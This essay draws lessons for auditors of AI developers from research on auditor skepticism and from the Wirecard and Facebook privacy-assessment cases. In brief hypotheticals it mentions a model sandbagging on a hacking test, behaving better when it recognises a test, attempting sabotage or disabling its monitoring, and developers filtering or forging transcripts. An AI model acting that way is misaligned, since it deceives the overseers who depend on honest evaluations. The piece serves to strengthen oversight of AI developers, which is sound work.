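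The age gap is probably smaller in AI, where the engineers may be as young as the evaluators, but the knowledge gap is larger. Even an excellent outside researcher knows less about a developer's training code than the people who wrote it, and every question risks revealing that. The evaluator may also admire the people being questioned, or hope to work with them. An accountant can justify obvious questions by pointing to a checklist, which an AI evaluator may not have.

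### Estimates checked in pieces

Some auditors work hard and still miss problems because they check each part of an argument separately. Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015), in *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, interviewed 24 very experienced auditors about estimates such as the value of an investment with no market price. The auditors could have made their own estimates and compared them with management's, but they overwhelmingly chose to verify management's estimates element by element. They reported failing to notice when an estimate conflicted with other internal data or with conditions outside the company, and relying too much on specialists to challenge critical assumptions.

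This was an interview study, so it can't show how many bad estimates get through. But it explains how an auditor can fill a file with evidence and still accept management's view. Suppose a developer puts the chance that its model attempts sabotage during a project at 10%, the chance that automated monitoring misses the attempt at 5%, and the chance that a human reviewer also misses it at 10%. Multiplying these gives a 0.05% risk of undetected sabotage. An auditor might find decent support for each number. But if the tricks that fool the monitor also fool the reviewer every time, the last number should be 100%, and the risk is 0.5%, ten times higher. The auditor would find this error only by checking whether the numbers depend on each other.

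Griffith and her coauthors blame standards and firm policies that emphasize verifying management's model, and the division of knowledge between auditors and specialists. They think audit firms took procedures that work for ordinary accounts, where there is little uncertainty, and applied them to estimates. Accounting firms that move into AI would be tempted to do the same. They might ask a machine learning specialist whether the monitoring test was sound and an accountant whether the paperwork was complete, but make nobody responsible for judging whether the safety argument makes sense. A specialist evaluator with one small team is less likely to split the work like this. It can still check each piece without judging the whole argument if it follows the outline of the developer's report, because the natural way to review a document is section by section.

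### Tests that somebody else built

AI evaluators often use tests that other people built, sometimes the AI developer itself. In an experiment with 173 audit practitioners, Li, Brazel and colleagues (2026) found that auditors are less curious about odd results from such tests than about results from their own (*Inheriting Versus Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors' Professional Skepticism*). A data test showed that a company's sales were mostly consistent with its financial data and industry trends, but one section of the data was inconsistent, which raised the possibility of fraud. One group read that they had developed the test themselves, a second that they had inherited it, and a third that they had inherited it with a detailed memo on how it was developed.

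NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* (2025) reports that 54% of participants who had developed the test said more work was needed and took the matter to their boss or the company's managers. Only 26% of those who inherited the test said more work was needed, compared with 34% of those who inherited it with a memo. The researchers think people feel less ownership of an inherited test, and they recommend writing memos. If the groups were about equal in size, the 28-point difference between developing and inheriting the test is very unlikely to be chance, but the 8-point difference with the memo easily could be. A memo takes so little effort that it is worth writing anyway.

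If a model did well on nineteen hacking tasks and strangely badly on the twentieth, an AI evaluator who had built the test would probably suspect a bug or wonder whether the model had underperformed on purpose, while one who had inherited the test might just record the score. Impressive tools may make this worse. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment in which researchers saw a "halo effect", with a tool's apparent sophistication influencing auditors' judgments about other things.

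### Investigations that find nothing

Most red flags have innocent explanations, but investigating them takes time and can strain relations with the client, and the auditor's supervisor notices both. Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, found that supervisors marked down staff when appropriate skepticism uncovered no misstatement. According to *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, a working paper on related experiments, supervisors did this even while acknowledging that the skepticism was appropriate, and junior auditors expected it. Getting a superior's approval before investigating did not protect them.

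Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) replicated this result in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, which has the same main title as the original study, but they tried and failed to reduce the effect. Marshall, Mullis and colleagues disagree about what the result means. In two experiments with practicing auditors, they separated the effects of the skeptical action, its outcome and the extra hours. They also found higher ratings for staff who uncovered a misstatement, but concluded that supervisors were rewarding success and did not penalize staff who found none, even for going over budget.

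The disagreement matters because misstatements are rare. Suppose a junior auditor investigates 20 red flags and one exposes a misstatement. If that success earns 10 points and each fruitless investigation loses 1, the junior scores minus 9 and would have done better to ignore every flag. If fruitless investigations carry no penalty, the junior scores 10. The true score is probably somewhere in between. The working paper notes that audit firms rank staff against colleagues at the same level, so a junior may fall behind even without an explicit penalty, because someone else had a lucky find or finished on time. It also reports that 26% of the auditors in its experiment had never detected a material misstatement.

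Skeptical auditors may have an even harder time in AI, because there are few confirmed disasters to prove them right and some doubts can't be settled at all. A financial auditor who suspects that an invoice is missing can usually find out, but an AI auditor who suspects that a model behaves better when it recognizes a test could spend three weeks on the question and still not know. A supervisor with a fixed budget might consider those weeks wasted. But small errors in developers' claims may be fairly common. If they are, an auditor who tests many claims would be right often enough to get some credit.

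Fruitless work is a bigger problem for auditors when deadlines are short. IFAC reports, in a summary of research, that time pressure and workload affect auditors' skepticism. AI audits will often be short, because the lowest level of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* typically takes a few weeks and developers want to release finished models. IFAC adds that the prospect of an inspection can make auditors more skeptical, unless they become preoccupied with documentation to satisfy the inspectors. AI auditors don't yet face such inspections.

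### Prompts, rewards and consultation

There is some evidence that simple reminders help. Saiewitz and his coauthors found that a prompt to be more skeptical made judgments more accurate without increasing the amount of follow-up. Telling people their Hurtt scores led them to do more follow-up but did not make them more accurate. In *Auditor Mindsets and Audits of Complex Estimates*, Griffith, Hammersley and colleagues (2015) found that auditors became better at identifying unreasonable estimates when put in a deliberative mindset, the open-minded state of people who are still weighing a decision. *Enhancing auditors' professional skepticism through nudges* reports that two gentle prompts, one about social norms and one about justification, also increased skepticism.

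*The Skeptic's Pause* (IAASB, 2026), a short video, encourages auditors to stop and consider whether their evidence is persuasive enough and whether they might be biased. An AI evaluator could easily write similar reminders, but Blum and Hatfield's results are a reason to expect only modest benefits, since a reminder that helps someone notice a problem may not give them the courage to raise it.

Rewards are a less reliable way to encourage skepticism. NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* (2021) describes three experiments by Joseph Brazel, Justin Leiby and Tammie Schaefer. In the first, 112 auditors with three to five years of experience reviewed a company whose sales had grown while other measures, such as its number of customers, had fallen. Half had read that they had earlier been rewarded for being skeptical even though they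 found nothing, and these auditors were less likely than the others to act on the new red flag. They apparently saw the reward as luck that would not last, and chose not to take the risk again. More severe red flags did not make them more skeptical, although they recognized the inconsistency.

The second experiment gave the same result for 36 professional auditors but the opposite for 52 graduate students, whom the reward encouraged. The researchers infer that auditors learn on the job not to expect thanks for a fruitless investigation. In the third, with 71 accounting students, half read that their supervisor consistently supported such work, which made them better at identifying and investigating red flags. Consistent support is a plausible remedy, but the best evidence for it comes from students, who had not yet learned on the job to distrust such support.

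NC State's *How to Build a Team of 'Appropriately Skeptical' Financial Statement Auditors* summarizes a study in which the same three researchers looked for supervisors who do reward fruitless skepticism. They asked 127 auditors to rate a junior who had properly investigated a red flag and found an innocent explanation. Of 19 possible influences, three were strongly associated with higher ratings: suspension of judgment, which is one of Hurtt's traits, having been rewarded for skepticism, and having worked where junior and senior staff consulted each other. With 19 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 62% chance of at least one false positive, so any one of these could be a fluke.

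Consultation also helped in Mokhtar's experiment. Auditors encouraged to bring in a senior colleague became almost as willing to challenge a rude client as a polite one, while venting or trying to accept the situation had no clear benefit. Consulting a senior colleague seems to help auditors act, even if it doesn't protect them from a poor evaluation afterwards. When Ricci and Rimkus shielded auditors from direct contact with uncooperative clients, the auditors still judged those clients riskier and were no longer deterred from investigating.

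*A Matter of Perspective* reports that evaluations improved when supervisors first imagined themselves in the junior's position. These supervisors were equally likely to rate appropriate skepticism as above expectations whether or not it found a misstatement. The head of an AI evaluation team could do the same without any new budget. Recording investigations that found nothing in the final report would also help, because readers could see what the team checked and that the work had a use.

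### Evaluators who already distrust developers

The experimenters studied accountants and accounting students, and there is a reasonable case that the results don't apply to AI evaluators. Many AI evaluators chose the work because they think advanced AI is dangerous and developers are too optimistic about it. They are often researchers who can read training code and propose a better test. Their colleagues are likely to admire a well-argued doubt even if it uncovers no problem, and an evaluator that published only reassuring reports would soon lose their respect. If Quadackers and his coauthors are right that distrust predicts skeptical decisions, these people should make unusually good auditors.

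This argument is probably right about noticing problems, since such an evaluator is much less likely than a junior accountant to find a weak safety argument convincing or to miss that two safeguards could fail together. It is weaker on whether evaluators will act on what they notice. Distrust doesn't give them more time or access, and an evaluator who needs the developer's cooperation has the same reasons as anyone else to drop an awkward request. An evaluator might also doubt that any developer can control a very capable model and still believe a former colleague who says that no stage of training scored the model's reasoning.

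The distrustful evaluators may also become less typical. If many more developers need audits, audit organizations will have to hire people with less experience and weaker convictions, who will be more like the participants in these experiments. Strong distrust can also lead to mistakes, because an evaluator who expects deception may read innocent gaps as evidence of it.

Even so, instead of accepting an assertion, a distrustful evaluator can tell readers what it could not check and which conclusions are affected. This requires no cooperation from the developer. Junior accountants rarely control the final report's content, but the people who run small evaluation groups often do, unless the developer has a right to edit it.

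## How Wirecard's auditor accepted false bank balances

Wirecard was a German payments company in the DAX 30, the index of the country's biggest listed companies. The Big Four accounting firm EY approved its accounts for about a decade. According to ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, Wirecard announced on June 22, 2020 that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in escrow accounts was missing. It filed for insolvency three days later.

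EY's working papers, which outsiders would normally never see, are the best source on what went wrong. A committee of inquiry in the German parliament appointed Martin Wambach and three colleagues from another audit firm, Rödl & Partner, to read them. Their findings are in the *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags* (2021), often called the Wambach report. They had only a month, concentrated on the audits for 2014 to 2016, and did not judge any audit as a whole. They also assumed that EY had done only the checks it wrote down, which may be unfair to EY in places.

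### The partner business and the trustee

When someone pays by card online, a company called an acquirer collects the money and passes it to the merchant. Wirecard had its own acquiring bank, but said it referred some merchants, such as gambling and pornography sites, to partner companies, mainly in Dubai, the Philippines and Singapore. The partners supposedly processed the payments and owed Wirecard a commission. In 2014 this business provided half of Wirecard's reported revenue and about three quarters of its operating profit before depreciation.

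Very little of the commission reached Wirecard, which left most of it in Asia as security because it had agreed to cover the partners' losses, for example if customers demanded refunds. From 2015, much of this money was supposed to be in accounts managed by a trustee in Singapore, Citadelle Corporate Services. According to KPMG's *Report concerning the independent special investigation* (2020), Wirecard's books for 2016 to 2018 showed partners paying about €1 billion into trustee accounts and €85 million into accounts at Wirecard's own bank. KPMG could check only the €85 million, about 8% of the total, against bank statements.

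The arrangement had a business rationale, but it removed the easiest test of whether the revenue was real. The partners could keep more security as the business grew, so Wirecard would have received almost no cash whether the business was growing fast or didn't exist. The partners never made a claim on the security, which should have made an auditor wonder why they needed so much of it.

### What EY accepted as proof

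To check Wirecard's partner business, EY's auditors visited one partner a year from 2015 to 2017. In 2015 they also made test purchases on merchants' websites and traced them in a partner's system. They asked the partners to confirm how much they owed Wirecard. The test purchases showed that some customers existed, but a handful of purchases couldn't show whether a partner processed €1 million or €1 billion.

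For the trustee accounts, EY relied on the trustee's agreements and its signed balance confirmations. The agreements gave Wirecard no right to bank statements or to a confirmation from the bank. *EY Under Fire for Wirecard Accounting* (Anderson, 2020) reports that EY did not request statements directly from the Singapore bank and used documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. In the 2018 audit, EY still seems to have checked the partner revenue only indirectly, through confirmations from the partners and the trustee, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*.

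The trustee's letter only repeated what a bank's records supposedly contained, though it looked like good evidence because the trustee was outside the company. EY also had reason to doubt that the trustee was independent. The company secretary of one partner had the same name and identity number as a person who had signed one of the trustee's confirmations in May 2016. The two documents showing this match were in EY's files, and Rödl & Partner found no sign that EY had looked into it.

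EY came close to discovering the problem in 2016, when the trustee's first reply did not support €150 million that Wirecard had reported. Wirecard's head of accounting told EY that the reply covered only "direct cash", not "trustee cash", and that a second confirmation would surely follow. The trustee sent the second confirmation to Wirecard the same day. The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023) describes this exchange and the trial testimony of Oliver Bellenhaus, a former Wirecard manager in Dubai, who told the Munich court that in later years he made fake bank statements and balance confirmations in the trustee's name. Bellenhaus was a defendant and had an interest in cooperating with prosecutors, but the emails about the €150 million do not depend on his testimony. An auditor who receives two contradictory answers from a trustee should ask the bank to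 confirm the balance.

EY accepted similar evidence about PayEasy, a partner in the Philippines that supposedly owed Wirecard €62.5 million at the end of 2014, or 18% of everything customers and partners owed the group. In March 2015, EY's forensic specialists, who investigate suspected fraud, tried to confirm that PayEasy existed. It had left the address Wirecard gave them, its website didn't work, and its phone number was always busy. On March 13, someone signing as PayEasy's financial controller emailed Wirecard's chief operating officer, saying that the official register was out of date. The chief operating officer forwarded the email to the chief financial officer, who forwarded it to EY, all within 31 minutes. EY recorded no check of the email and closed the matter without objections.

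The investigators classified the email as internal evidence because Wirecard's managers had delivered it. It was worded as if it came from an outside source, but EY had no way of knowing who wrote it.

The Dubai partner reported revenue of hundreds of millions of dollars for 2016, while an outside credit agency's figure in EY's files was $3 million. Credit agencies can be badly wrong about private companies, but a gap that large needed an explanation, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had sought one.

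### A qualified opinion withdrawn in a week

In the 2016 audit, EY noticed a problem and began to act on it. An EY partner in India had passed on allegations that senior Wirecard managers secretly owned part of a fund that had sold Wirecard a group of Indian companies. Staff were allegedly inventing revenue to increase the final payment Wirecard would owe the fund. The partner also said the Indian companies' finance chief had asked what "personal compensation" would persuade an auditor to approve the revenue.

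EY's forensic team opened an investigation, but for months Wirecard failed to produce reliable data. Its chief financial officer offered to disclose his personal finances but withdrew the offer four days later. On March 29, 2017, EY warned the supervisory board, which oversees a German company's managers, that it would qualify its opinion unless it received evidence on more than 20 open questions.

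Seven days later, EY gave the group accounts a clean opinion. The day before that opinion, its forensic team had reported signs that someone had deliberately inflated profits in India, and had marked the other three allegations as pending. The audit team resolved all four allegations mainly by relying on oral and written explanations from Wirecard's management board. The head of accounting, whom the whistleblower had accused of directing the false revenue, was among those who signed a statement denying any stake in the fund. In its planning presentation for the audit, EY had told the team that managers' statements were weaker than outside evidence and needed support.

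Here EY plainly accepted an assertion. Its conclusion depended on claims it had not corroborated, and its clean opinion did not disclose this. The trustee accounts are less clear-cut, because EY did have letters that appeared to come from outside the company. But if Bellenhaus's testimony is true, some of those letters came from a Wirecard manager and so corroborated nothing.

The timing probably mattered. Wirecard had scheduled its annual press conference for April 6, and a qualified opinion the day before would have alarmed investors and lenders. Wirecard often delivered evidence just before EY was due to sign. An auditor should treat late delivery as a warning, but late delivery also leaves no time to check the evidence.

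### What the banks would have told EY

The trustee accounts were supposedly at OCBC, a large bank in Singapore. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor its trustee had ever had an escrow account there, according to Fortune (2020). If EY had asked OCBC directly, it would probably have exposed the false balances years earlier. OCBC might have refused to discuss the accounts without the trustee's permission, but EY could then have asked the trustee for it, and an honest trustee would have had little reason to refuse.

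An auditor can be deceived even when it contacts a bank directly. In late 2019 Wirecard said that a new trustee had moved the money to two banks in the Philippines. On March 4, 2020, KPMG staff visited one of them, and a branch employee told them the bank was holding the balances for Wirecard. Two weeks later EY received confirmations that appeared to come from both banks. KPMG still wanted the departments responsible for such inquiries to send it confirmations directly. By late April it had not received them, which Wirecard blamed on the pandemic.

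In June the two banks disowned the documents and said that Wirecard was not a client. On June 18, Wirecard disclosed that EY could not obtain sufficient evidence for the €1.9 billion and that there were signs of spurious confirmations. Four days later Wirecard's board said that the money probably did not exist, as BTW Media recounts. EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts, though the missing evidence should have led it to withhold approval earlier.

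The Italian dairy group Parmalat had fooled its auditor in a simpler way before it collapsed in 2003. The auditor reportedly sent a request to Bank of America through Parmalat's own mail, then accepted a forged letter in which the bank seemed to confirm that a subsidiary held almost €4 billion. A document is weak evidence when the audited company controls how it reaches the auditor, even if it has a bank's letterhead.

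### Why KPMG reached a different answer

Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG in October 2019, after the *Financial Times* reported that much of the partner revenue might be fictitious. KPMG chose its own procedures and reported only to the supervisory board. It asked for the original card transactions, the partners' contracts with merchants, and statements and confirmations from the banks.

Instead, Wirecard mostly offered the kinds of evidence EY had accepted, including the partners' invoices and balance confirmations, the trustee's letters, and screenshots of transaction volumes. KPMG found this insufficient because it covered only Wirecard's dealings with each partner, not the whole chain from the shopper's card to the bank account. Almost all the documents were electronic copies that KPMG could not authenticate, and some arrived months late. KPMG concluded that it could not determine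 whether the revenue for 2016 to 2018 existed, and called this an "obstacle to the investigation".

KPMG had to decide whether particular accusations against Wirecard were true, so it could hardly start by assuming that the company's documents were genuine. It also had the documents the newspaper had published. EY had the broader task of deciding whether the accounts as a whole were fair, and German standards let an auditor assume that documents are genuine unless something suggests otherwise. But by 2017 EY knew about the Indian allegations and had searched for PayEasy without success, so it no longer had good reason to trust Wirecard's documents either.

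KPMG could admit failure at fairly little risk, because it had no annual opinion to sign and could write that it did not know. EY's rules also allowed it to report missing evidence, but doing so could have set off a crisis at a client it expected to audit again the next year. This difference mattered more than who commissioned the work, since under German law the supervisory board also engages the regular auditor, and Wirecard was paying both firms.

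KPMG did not prove the fraud, and some of its interim findings were too reassuring. Wirecard gave it more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019. The records matched the partners' statements to within 0.017%, and KPMG had so far seen nothing to raise significant doubts about their authenticity. But the same people could have produced both the records and the statements, in which case even a perfect match would be no evidence that the business existed. KPMG planned to compare the records with bank payments and to ask merchants to confirm a sample, which would have been much better tests.

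Wirecard also presented KPMG's failure to verify the revenue as good news. Wirecard's *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020) announced that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of false accounts. A few days later, Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) described the revenue as verified by the standards of an annual audit. According to ZDNet's *Auditor warned Wirecard KPMG report needed ‘context’ ahead of accounts scandal*, EY had warned Wirecard the day before KPMG's report came out that, on paper, KPMG could not account for about half of the company's revenue and all of its operating profit. EY complained that the report lacked context and that people could misread it.

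AI auditors should expect the same treatment. The statement "We asked for the safeguard's logs and did not get them" is harder to misuse than "We found no evidence that the safeguard failed," which is easy to quote in a press release.

### The sanctions and EY's defense

APAS, the German audit regulator, fined EY €500,000 in 2023 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other companies of public interest. It also fined several individual auditors. Its review found "grave" and "repeated" violations of professional duties, PYMNTS reports. EY did not challenge the decision in court but said it disagreed with the findings.

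EY blames "collusive acts of fraud", as quoted in Payments Industry Intelligence's *Damning report into EY audit of Wirecard fraud released*. This is partly right, because managers, business partners and a trustee who all lie can defeat many ordinary audit procedures, and even KPMG heard a false story inside a real bank. But collusion doesn't explain why EY failed to ask OCBC about the accounts. It also doesn't excuse the 2016 audit, in which EY listed the missing evidence itself and then signed without most of it.

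The courts have been slower than the regulator. Former chief executive Markus Braun went on trial in Munich in December 2022, along with Bellenhaus and the head of accounting. Braun denied the charges. In a separate case, a Munich court voided Wirecard's 2017 and 2018 accounts because they materially overstated its assets. BTW Media notes that the court did not need to decide whether particular bank confirmations were forged. Investors and Wirecard's insolvency administrator have also sued EY for damages.

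### Logs and transcripts from an AI developer

An AI developer can control how evidence reaches its auditor, as Wirecard did. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model ever tries to disable its monitoring while working for the developer's staff. The developer sends 1,000 transcripts (records of the model's work), a log file and a table of test results. The auditor reads all of this material and finds no attempts.

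If the model misbehaved in 0.2% of sessions and the auditor had drawn the 1,000 transcripts at random, it would have had about an 86% chance of seeing at least one case. But if the monitoring system had cut off every session in which the model misbehaved, and an engineer exported only sessions that ended normally, the auditor would see no cases however many transcripts it read, even though every transcript was real and nobody had lied.

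Forgery is a lesser worry at most developers, but it would be much easier than it was for Wirecard. A language model can write thousands of plausible transcripts in an afternoon. An auditor therefore can't infer much from records being long, detailed and consistent with each other.

AI auditors also have fewer outside parties to ask for confirmation than financial auditors, who can ask a company's banks. A cloud provider may be able to confirm how much computing a developer used, but usually only the developer has records of what its model did internally. The auditor's best option is to get those records with as little handling by the developer's staff as possible. It could search the log system itself, or write a search and watch an engineer run it. It could also choose sessions by number from the full list and run some of its own tests on the model. Staff who wanted to deceive the auditor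 would then have to alter the underlying records in advance, without knowing which ones the auditor would pick.

An outside contractor that runs tests for the developer could mislead the auditor, as Wirecard's trustee did, if it works from a file that the developer prepared. The auditor should ask where the contractor got its data and, if possible, check that source directly.

Developers sometimes have good reasons to filter the transcripts they give auditors, such as protecting customers' privacy or avoiding the risk of leaking an unfixed security flaw. The auditor could then write the filter or inspect a sample of what it removes. If the developer allows neither, the auditor can still tell readers that the developer selected the transcripts and that nobody outside the company saw the rest.

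## The outside assessments of Facebook's privacy program

Wirecard controlled the documents its auditor saw, while Facebook wrote the standard that its outside privacy assessor applied. A company that writes the standard it is assessed against can pass an honest assessment without protecting anyone.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US agency for consumer privacy, accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, for example by sharing users' information with the developers of outside apps even when users had limited who could see it. Facebook agreed to settle in 2011, and the FTC issued the final order in July 2012. Facebook had to run a privacy program and hire an independent professional to assess it within 180 days and then every two years for 20 years, according to *Will public release of privacy audits be the wave of the future*, an article from the IAPP, an association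 of privacy professionals.

FTC officials expected a lot from these assessments. One said auditors would make sure Facebook and Google, which was under a similar order, were "actually meeting the commitments" in their privacy policies. Another said the agency did not want an auditor who would "just rubber stamp their procedures". Both quotations appear in Megan Gray's *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018). Gray, a former FTC employee and a fellow at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, read the released versions of both companies' assessments and called them "woefully inadequate".

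### How PwC's assessments worked

PwC assessed both companies in attestation engagements. Facebook's managers described the privacy program in a written assertion. They also chose both the criteria for judging it and the policies and procedures, called controls, that were supposed to meet those criteria. PwC then tested the controls and gave an opinion.

According to PwC's report, Facebook's management had developed "company-specific criteria" suited to the company's size and activities. Facebook said it used the accounting profession's detailed published criteria for privacy programs as a benchmark, but Gray found that the company's list did not resemble them. The FTC's order required the assessor to explain why the controls were appropriate, and Gray thought PwC had mostly repeated the order's wording.

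PwC concluded that Facebook's controls gave "reasonable assurance" of protecting users' privacy in the two years to February 11, 2017, CBS News reported. But the opinion was "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion", according to Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018). PwC had found that the controls worked when judged against a program Facebook itself had described, which a reader could easily mistake for a finding that Facebook protected users' data well.

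Gray calls this circular, as if PwC had certified the program because management said it was good. That is a little unfair, since PwC did test the controls. Gray also quotes a security expert's better comparison, in which the company designs its own high-jump bar, writes down how high it is and jumps over it, and the certifier confirms the jump. IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* makes the same criticism and notes that PwC appeared to concede the point to *The New York Times*.

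The standards in these assessments could be so low that a company could meet them and still misuse its users' data. PwC's assessment of Google covered seven points, such as whether the company had a written privacy program and employees working on it. PwC confirmed, among other things, that Google had a public privacy policy, trained some of its employees and gave managers a form to fill in when a privacy issue arose.

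Gray also found no sign that either company had mapped how personal information moved through its systems and out to other companies. Without such a map, an assessor can check the controls that managers list but has trouble noticing a route that has no controls.

The tests themselves are harder to judge. PwC wrote that it had tested Google's controls through some combination of inquiry, observation, inspection and examination. Gray points out that an inquiry test could have meant asking employees to repeat what management had asserted. It could also have been a tough interview backed by documents. Gray had only heavily redacted reports, so the study is stronger evidence that the criteria were weak than that PwC tested the controls badly.

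### What PwC could have found about Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy that obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users from the developer of a personality quiz app. The app collected information about people who took the quiz and their friends, which Facebook allowed at the time, but the developer broke Facebook's rules by passing the data on.

Most of the collection happened in 2014, before the period covered by PwC's 2017 report, so PwC can't be blamed for missing it in that report. But in December 2015, ten months into that period, Facebook executives learned that Cambridge Analytica had the data. They didn't tell the affected users, and CBS News could not tell from the report whether they had informed PwC. A newspaper reported the story that month, so PwC could have found out without Facebook's help.

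Facebook responded by asking the developer and Cambridge Analytica to certify that they had deleted the data. Once they certified this, Facebook considered the matter closed. It had accepted an assertion from a company it already suspected of misusing its data. If PwC had asked for a list of known cases of misuse and followed this one from start to finish, it would probably have seen that Facebook's control over developers was weak.

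Facebook may have concealed the case, PwC may never have asked, or PwC may have known about it and thought it too minor to affect the opinion. Outsiders cannot tell which because of the redactions, and the explanations reflect very differently on PwC.

Other problems were outside the scope of the assessment. PwC's job was to test Facebook's controls, so it had no duty to search a developer's computers for stolen data or to decide whether apps should be able to collect information about users' friends. For years Facebook also gave phone makers and other hardware companies special access to profiles, and some could retrieve information about friends who thought they had blocked such sharing. Facebook argued that the order allowed this because the companies were "service providers", according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*. PwC may have accepted that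 argument, in which case it would have had no reason to test whether those friends had consented.

In 2019 the US government alleged that Facebook had failed to maintain a privacy program reasonably designed to address privacy risks, and had done too little about the risks from app developers. The allegation was close to the opposite of PwC's opinion. Facebook settled without admitting or denying it.

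PwC's work for Facebook is a borderline case of accepting an assertion. PwC's conclusion depended on Facebook's choice of criteria, and PwC disclosed this, but in a phrase that few readers would understand. An auditor of an AI developer could similarly check only whether the developer follows its own safety framework, and could then truthfully report full compliance even if the framework left out the most serious risk.

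A favorable assessment can also make it harder for a regulator to act against a company. Gray cites the FTC's 2015 case against the identity-protection company LifeLock. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented, arguing that the agency should not fault a company's data security if an outside assessor had approved it.

### The clause on evidence

Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept much stricter terms in the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019). The parties signed it in July 2019, and it took effect in April 2020 after a federal court approved it.

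Under the new order, the assessor must identify the specific evidence it examined, including documents, samples, tests and interviews, and explain why that evidence is "sufficient to justify the Assessor's findings". No finding may "rely primarily on assertions or attestations" by Facebook's management, and the assessor must sign a statement that none did.

The order bars findings that rely "primarily" on management's assertions, so most of the support has to come from elsewhere. If it had barred only findings that relied solely on assertions, an assessor could have complied by adding one screenshot to a manager's word that Facebook deleted data on time. The order doesn't say how to measure reliance, so an assessor still has a lot of discretion. The clause also covers only management's assertions, so an assessor could arguably base a finding on interviews with engineers who aren't managers.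 The PCAOB's rule on inquiry is broader and covers all company personnel.

Other parts of the order make the clause easier to follow. Facebook must disclose all material facts to the assessor and give it all relevant information that isn't legally privileged. If Facebook confirms that a developer has misused the data of 500 or more users, it must report this to the assessor and the FTC within 30 days. Keeping a case like Cambridge Analytica from the assessor would have violated this rule.

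The assessor must keep its documents for five years and hand them to the FTC within ten days of a request, and it can't withhold them as confidential. FTC staff can therefore read the working papers, as PCAOB inspectors do. Facebook still selects the assessor, but the FTC has to approve the choice, and Facebook can remove the assessor only with a majority vote of a committee of independent directors.

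The order sets looser requirements for Facebook's executives. Mark Zuckerberg must regularly certify that the company complies, but he may rely on personal knowledge, written confirmations from staff and summaries of privacy reviews. That is reasonable if the assessor then tests what the staff have confirmed, but otherwise Zuckerberg's certification adds little to the staff's confirmations.

### What the new assessor found

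Facebook chose the consulting firm Protiviti, and the FTC and the Department of Justice approved the choice. Protiviti's first report was more than 230 pages long and covered the six months from October 25, 2020 to April 22, 2021. The news service MLex obtained a redacted summary, which Mike Swift described in *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'* (2021).

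Protiviti said it had worked independently and had not relied on management's assertions. It based its evaluation on principles from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, so Facebook no longer had sole control over the benchmark. It found the program "appropriately comprehensive", with the main foundations in place. But it found gaps and weaknesses that required "substantial additional work", and thought Facebook had moved too slowly in several areas.

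In a letter accompanying the report, Facebook (2021) said it was responding to three broad observations by making its central privacy staff more independent, improving how employees documented compliance, and automating more of the work. Better documentation would help future assessors, because if employees carry out a control but keep no record of it, an assessor can do little except ask them whether they did it.

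The public can't tell how well Protiviti followed the clause on evidence. The released report omits even how many documents Protiviti reviewed and how many people it interviewed, according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*. Swift explains that a 2019 Supreme Court decision largely obliged the FTC to accept Facebook's view of what was confidential. Outside readers therefore have only Protiviti's assertion that it didn't rely on management, although the FTC can check it.

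### The FTC's case since 2023

In May 2023 the FTC relied heavily on Protiviti's report when it proposed tightening the order again. Its *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* listed weaknesses in areas such as risk assessment, reviews of new products, incident handling, data deletion and employee training. The FTC considered the problems with outside developers especially significant because they had led to the previous case. It said the number of gaps and the seriousness of the worst ones together created substantial risks to the public.

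Most of the roughly one thousand numbered paragraphs on the privacy program in the FTC's *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause* are redacted in full in the public version. In one surviving piece of testimony, a witness said that to be sure a feature never used certain data, you would have to work through "the long tail of things", including systems that people rarely use. An auditor who wants to confirm that an AI developer never trained a model in a certain way faces a similar search.

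The FTC also accused the company, by then called Meta, of misleading users about two features. In one case, Facebook had promised in 2018 that an app would stop receiving a user's nonpublic data if the user hadn't opened it for 90 days. When an app requested data through someone's login, Facebook's software checked whether that person was still active. But the app could also use the login to request data about the person's friends who had once used the app, and the software didn't check whether those friends had stopped using it. This affected about 17.4 million people.

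A Facebook engineer noticed the mistake in June 2020, more than two years after the feature launched. PwC had assessed Facebook's safeguards in early 2019 and evidently hadn't found it. An assessor who read the policy, or even confirmed that the software contained a 90-day check, would have been satisfied. To catch the mistake, the assessor could have created two linked test accounts, left one unused for 90 days and requested its data through the other. Facebook's representative said the engineers wouldn't have known to test for this, so an outside assessor could easily have missed it too.

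The other feature was Messenger Kids, an app that was supposed to let children talk only to contacts their parents had approved. Coding errors let thousands of children join group chats or video calls with unapproved contacts. Facebook discovered the text chat problem when an employee noticed his own child talking to one. Both cases predate Protiviti's review period, so they can't be used to judge its work. They do suggest that even under a demanding rule on evidence, some errors would be found only by chance.

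The FTC proposed barring Meta from profiting from the data of users under 18. It also proposed barring Meta from releasing new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program had no material gaps. The second restriction would give the assessor much more power, but it would also give Meta far more reason to pressure the assessor.

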